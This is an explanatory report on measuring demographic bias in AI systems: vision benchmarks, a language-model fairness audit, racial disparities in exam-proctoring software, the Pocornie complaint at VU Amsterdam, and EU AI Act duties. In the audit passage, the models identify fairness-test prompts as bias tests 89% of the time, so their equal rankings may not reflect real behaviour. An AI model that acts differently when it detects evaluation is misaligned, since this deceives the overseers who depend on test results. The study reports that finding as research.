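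Across eight computer vision tasks, models tended to do best on younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied by model. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin, while MTCNN did best on women of the same ancestry and skin type. A developer can't assume that a disparity found in one detector will appear in another.

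Xiang and colleagues also used FHIBE to find a likely spurious correlation in CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with descriptions. They had CLIP classify scenes as indoor or outdoor, with the person visible and then masked. Masking made CLIP more accurate on indoor pictures and less accurate on outdoor ones, so it apparently treated a person as a sign of an outdoor scene. The effect was especially strong for people of African ancestry.

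FHIBE also has gaps. Its pictures fall into 1,234 groups when divided by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and half of those groups contain nine pictures or fewer. People also tend to be closer to the camera and nearer the centre than in pictures from the Web. That is probably why many models did better on FHIBE than on older benchmarks, and a model that scores well on it may not do as well on a crowded street.

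Benchmarks can even give opposite results about which group is worse off. In tests of detectors that look for whole people, accuracy was higher for darker skin on FHIBE but higher for lighter skin on an older dataset called FACET. For one detector, Xiang and colleagues traced the difference in FHIBE largely to how much of the body was visible. In pictures that showed most of it, they found no significant difference by skin tone.

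### When the test produces the result

An audit of a language model can also mislead because the model may react to how the questions are arranged. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to reproduce a puzzling result from a test about charitable aid. Models had favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but had penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

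In September 2026 the researchers reported on 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most requests concerned hiring, lending or emergency medicine. For each field, the researchers paired each of 12 descriptions of applicants or patients with 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four cases.

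The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's, in each field and question format. None of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's position in a ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that order matters more.

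When four applications were identical except for a single detail (the name, a hobby or a neighbourhood), the models always ranked them equal. But when asked the purpose of such a request, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Because the purpose was so obvious, the equal rankings can't show how a model would treat two real applicants. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which made the purpose much less obvious.

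A mistake in the design almost produced a false alarm as well. In one set of reworded requests, ratings averaged 3.01 for applications with Black names and 3.43 for those with white names, because the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications more often. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap disappeared.

Finding no difference does not prove equal treatment either, because a test can miss small disparities. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the medical rankings to check what their test could detect. They recovered disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 standard deviations but could not distinguish 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In the hiring ratings, Black names had a slight advantage of 0.047 points before correction.

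These results don't rule out an effect of names on sentiment scores. The models rated applications, not the emotion in a sentence. Names were also the only sign of group membership, so the results don't contradict the findings on dialect. The average racial difference in the 2018 sentiment competition was about a hundredth of the scale, which would be 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The hiring test could have missed an effect that small, because it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.064 points. The medical test, however, could detect differences as small as 0.026 points.

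Sentiment tools don't all have the same problems. VADER scores one text at a time from a list of words, so its scores can't change because a text is part of a test or comes first in a batch. A language model's scores might change for either reason. Anyone testing a language model for sentiment bias should shuffle the order of the texts and use the same sentences for every group. Planting a known bias in the results also helps to check that the test can find it.

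### Exam software that loses faces

During the pandemic, many universities used proctoring software, which watches students through their webcams while they take exams at home. It flags signs of possible cheating, such as a face that disappears from the picture. If the detector fails to find an honest student's face, the student can therefore look suspicious.

At the University of Louisville, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, examined the reports that one such program, Respondus Monitor, had produced on 357 students in four science courses. They classified skin tone from the photographs that students took at the start of the exam:

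| Skin tone | Students | Exam time with face detected | Flags per exam | "Missing from frame" flags per exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 78% | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 187 | 87% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Lighter | 129 | 92% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Students with darker skin made up 11% of the sample and received about a third of the flags. An instructor could easily overlook this, because the program gave 82% of all students its lowest priority for review. A few students with dozens of flags could raise the average for a group of 41, but the differences were also significant in tests less sensitive to outliers.

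To check for other explanations, the researchers watched the videos of 298 students. Twelve students showed possible cheating, and none of them was Black. The groups did not differ clearly in how often students moved out of view or covered their faces. Students with darker or medium skin more often had a light behind or beside them. Light direction didn't predict flags in the sample as a whole, but the researchers did not measure how dark each face appeared. The study is good evidence of an error disparity, but it doesn't show how much of the disparity comes from the camera and how much from the detector's training.

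Proctoring companies recommend extra lighting for students with darker skin. This may help the detector, but it leaves the fault in place and makes the student work around it. Yoder-Himes and colleagues warn that the request can add stress just before an exam.

### One student's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, had similar trouble with another program, Proctorio, in 2020 and 2021. It showed her messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and several times she had to log in again during an exam. According to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), she said Proctorio recognised her only after she added a light.

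She complained to the university, which denied that the software had discriminated. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation. Proctorio told the university that an outside investigation had found nothing wrong.

Pocornie then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which reviews complaints of discrimination. In December 2022 it issued an interim decision in her favour, and its *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains the reasoning. She could not effectively examine the software, and rulings of the EU's Court of Justice allow a person in that position to rely on more general evidence. Published research showed that face detectors tend to work less well on darker skin, and both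 sides agreed that she had had problems. Together, these facts created a presumption of discrimination.

The university now had ten weeks to show that the software had not discriminated. Its evidence up to then was not enough, because the investigation Proctorio cited was not public and the university's own data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students.

In October 2023 the institute decided that the use of the software had not discriminated against her. It accepted the university's conclusion from the login records that she had not had significantly more trouble than others. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the institute attributed her problems to other causes, including a poor connection and her glasses. But the institute also found that the university had taken seven months to deal with her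 complaint, and attributed the delay to racial discrimination.

The decision concerned one student, and the judgment, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, does not rule out discrimination by such software in other situations. It was also not binding, since the institute's decisions resemble court judgments but have only advisory force, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025). The university still apologised, and in VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) it promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider remote exams.

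Critics in Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) disputed the university's statistics and objected that the institute had judged the case in isolation. The second objection points to a real difficulty, because comparing one student with her classmates shows whether she had unusual trouble, not whether dark-skinned students as a group had more trouble. The group comparison requires knowing the other students' skin tone.

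One person's logins give very little evidence of whether a program is biased. Suppose a program fails in 12% of logins by dark-skinned students and 3% of logins by everyone else. A dark-skinned student who logs in ten times has a 38% chance of exactly one failure. If the program treated her like everyone else, that chance would still be 23%. So one failure in ten hardly distinguishes a fair program from one that fails her group four times as often.

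Finding that glasses contributed to a failure does not rule out skin tone, because the effects of the two can add up. In the model fitted to the worse kiosk's failures, the failure rate was about 37% for someone with glasses and the darkest skin, compared with 3% for someone with glasses and the lightest skin. Proctorio is a different program, so these figures do not show what happened to Pocornie, only that an individual failure can have several causes at once.

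Researchers can investigate proctoring software itself, but students who have to take an exam with it rarely can. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) investigated four proctoring programs used in law exams, including possible bias by skin tone.

### What the law requires

The institute did not fault VU Amsterdam for not having the software tested for discrimination in advance. It accepted that the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic. European equal-treatment law forbids a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, even if the organisation didn't intend to discriminate. But the law is mostly enforced after someone complains, and it doesn't generally require a buyer to measure failure rates by group beforehand.

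European law adopted in 2024 goes further. The Council of Europe describes its own legal instrument and the EU's as a significant change in how Europe governs AI. The EU's instrument, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), classes software that monitors students for cheating during tests as high-risk. Article 10 requires that the data for such systems represent the intended users well enough and be examined for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

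The Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This addresses missing labels, although someone still has to collect them. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify a fairness metric, so two developers could measure the same face matcher differently and reach different conclusions.

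These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Under the Act, most systems already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. An old detector can therefore stay in use for years without a new test.

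Text sentiment analysis largely falls outside these rules. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a program that scores the anger in tweets doesn't count. It would have to meet the testing duties only if it were part of another high-risk use, such as screening job applicants.

Even careful measurement by group doesn't settle whether a system discriminates under the law. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) examined for the Dutch institute how far quantitative methods can measure and prevent discrimination. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports on that work. In Louisville, the share of the exam during which the program detected students' faces was 14 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned students than for darker-skinned students. A court could treat such a gap as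 evidence, but it would still have to decide whether preventing cheating justified the gap and whether the university could have used a less harmful method.
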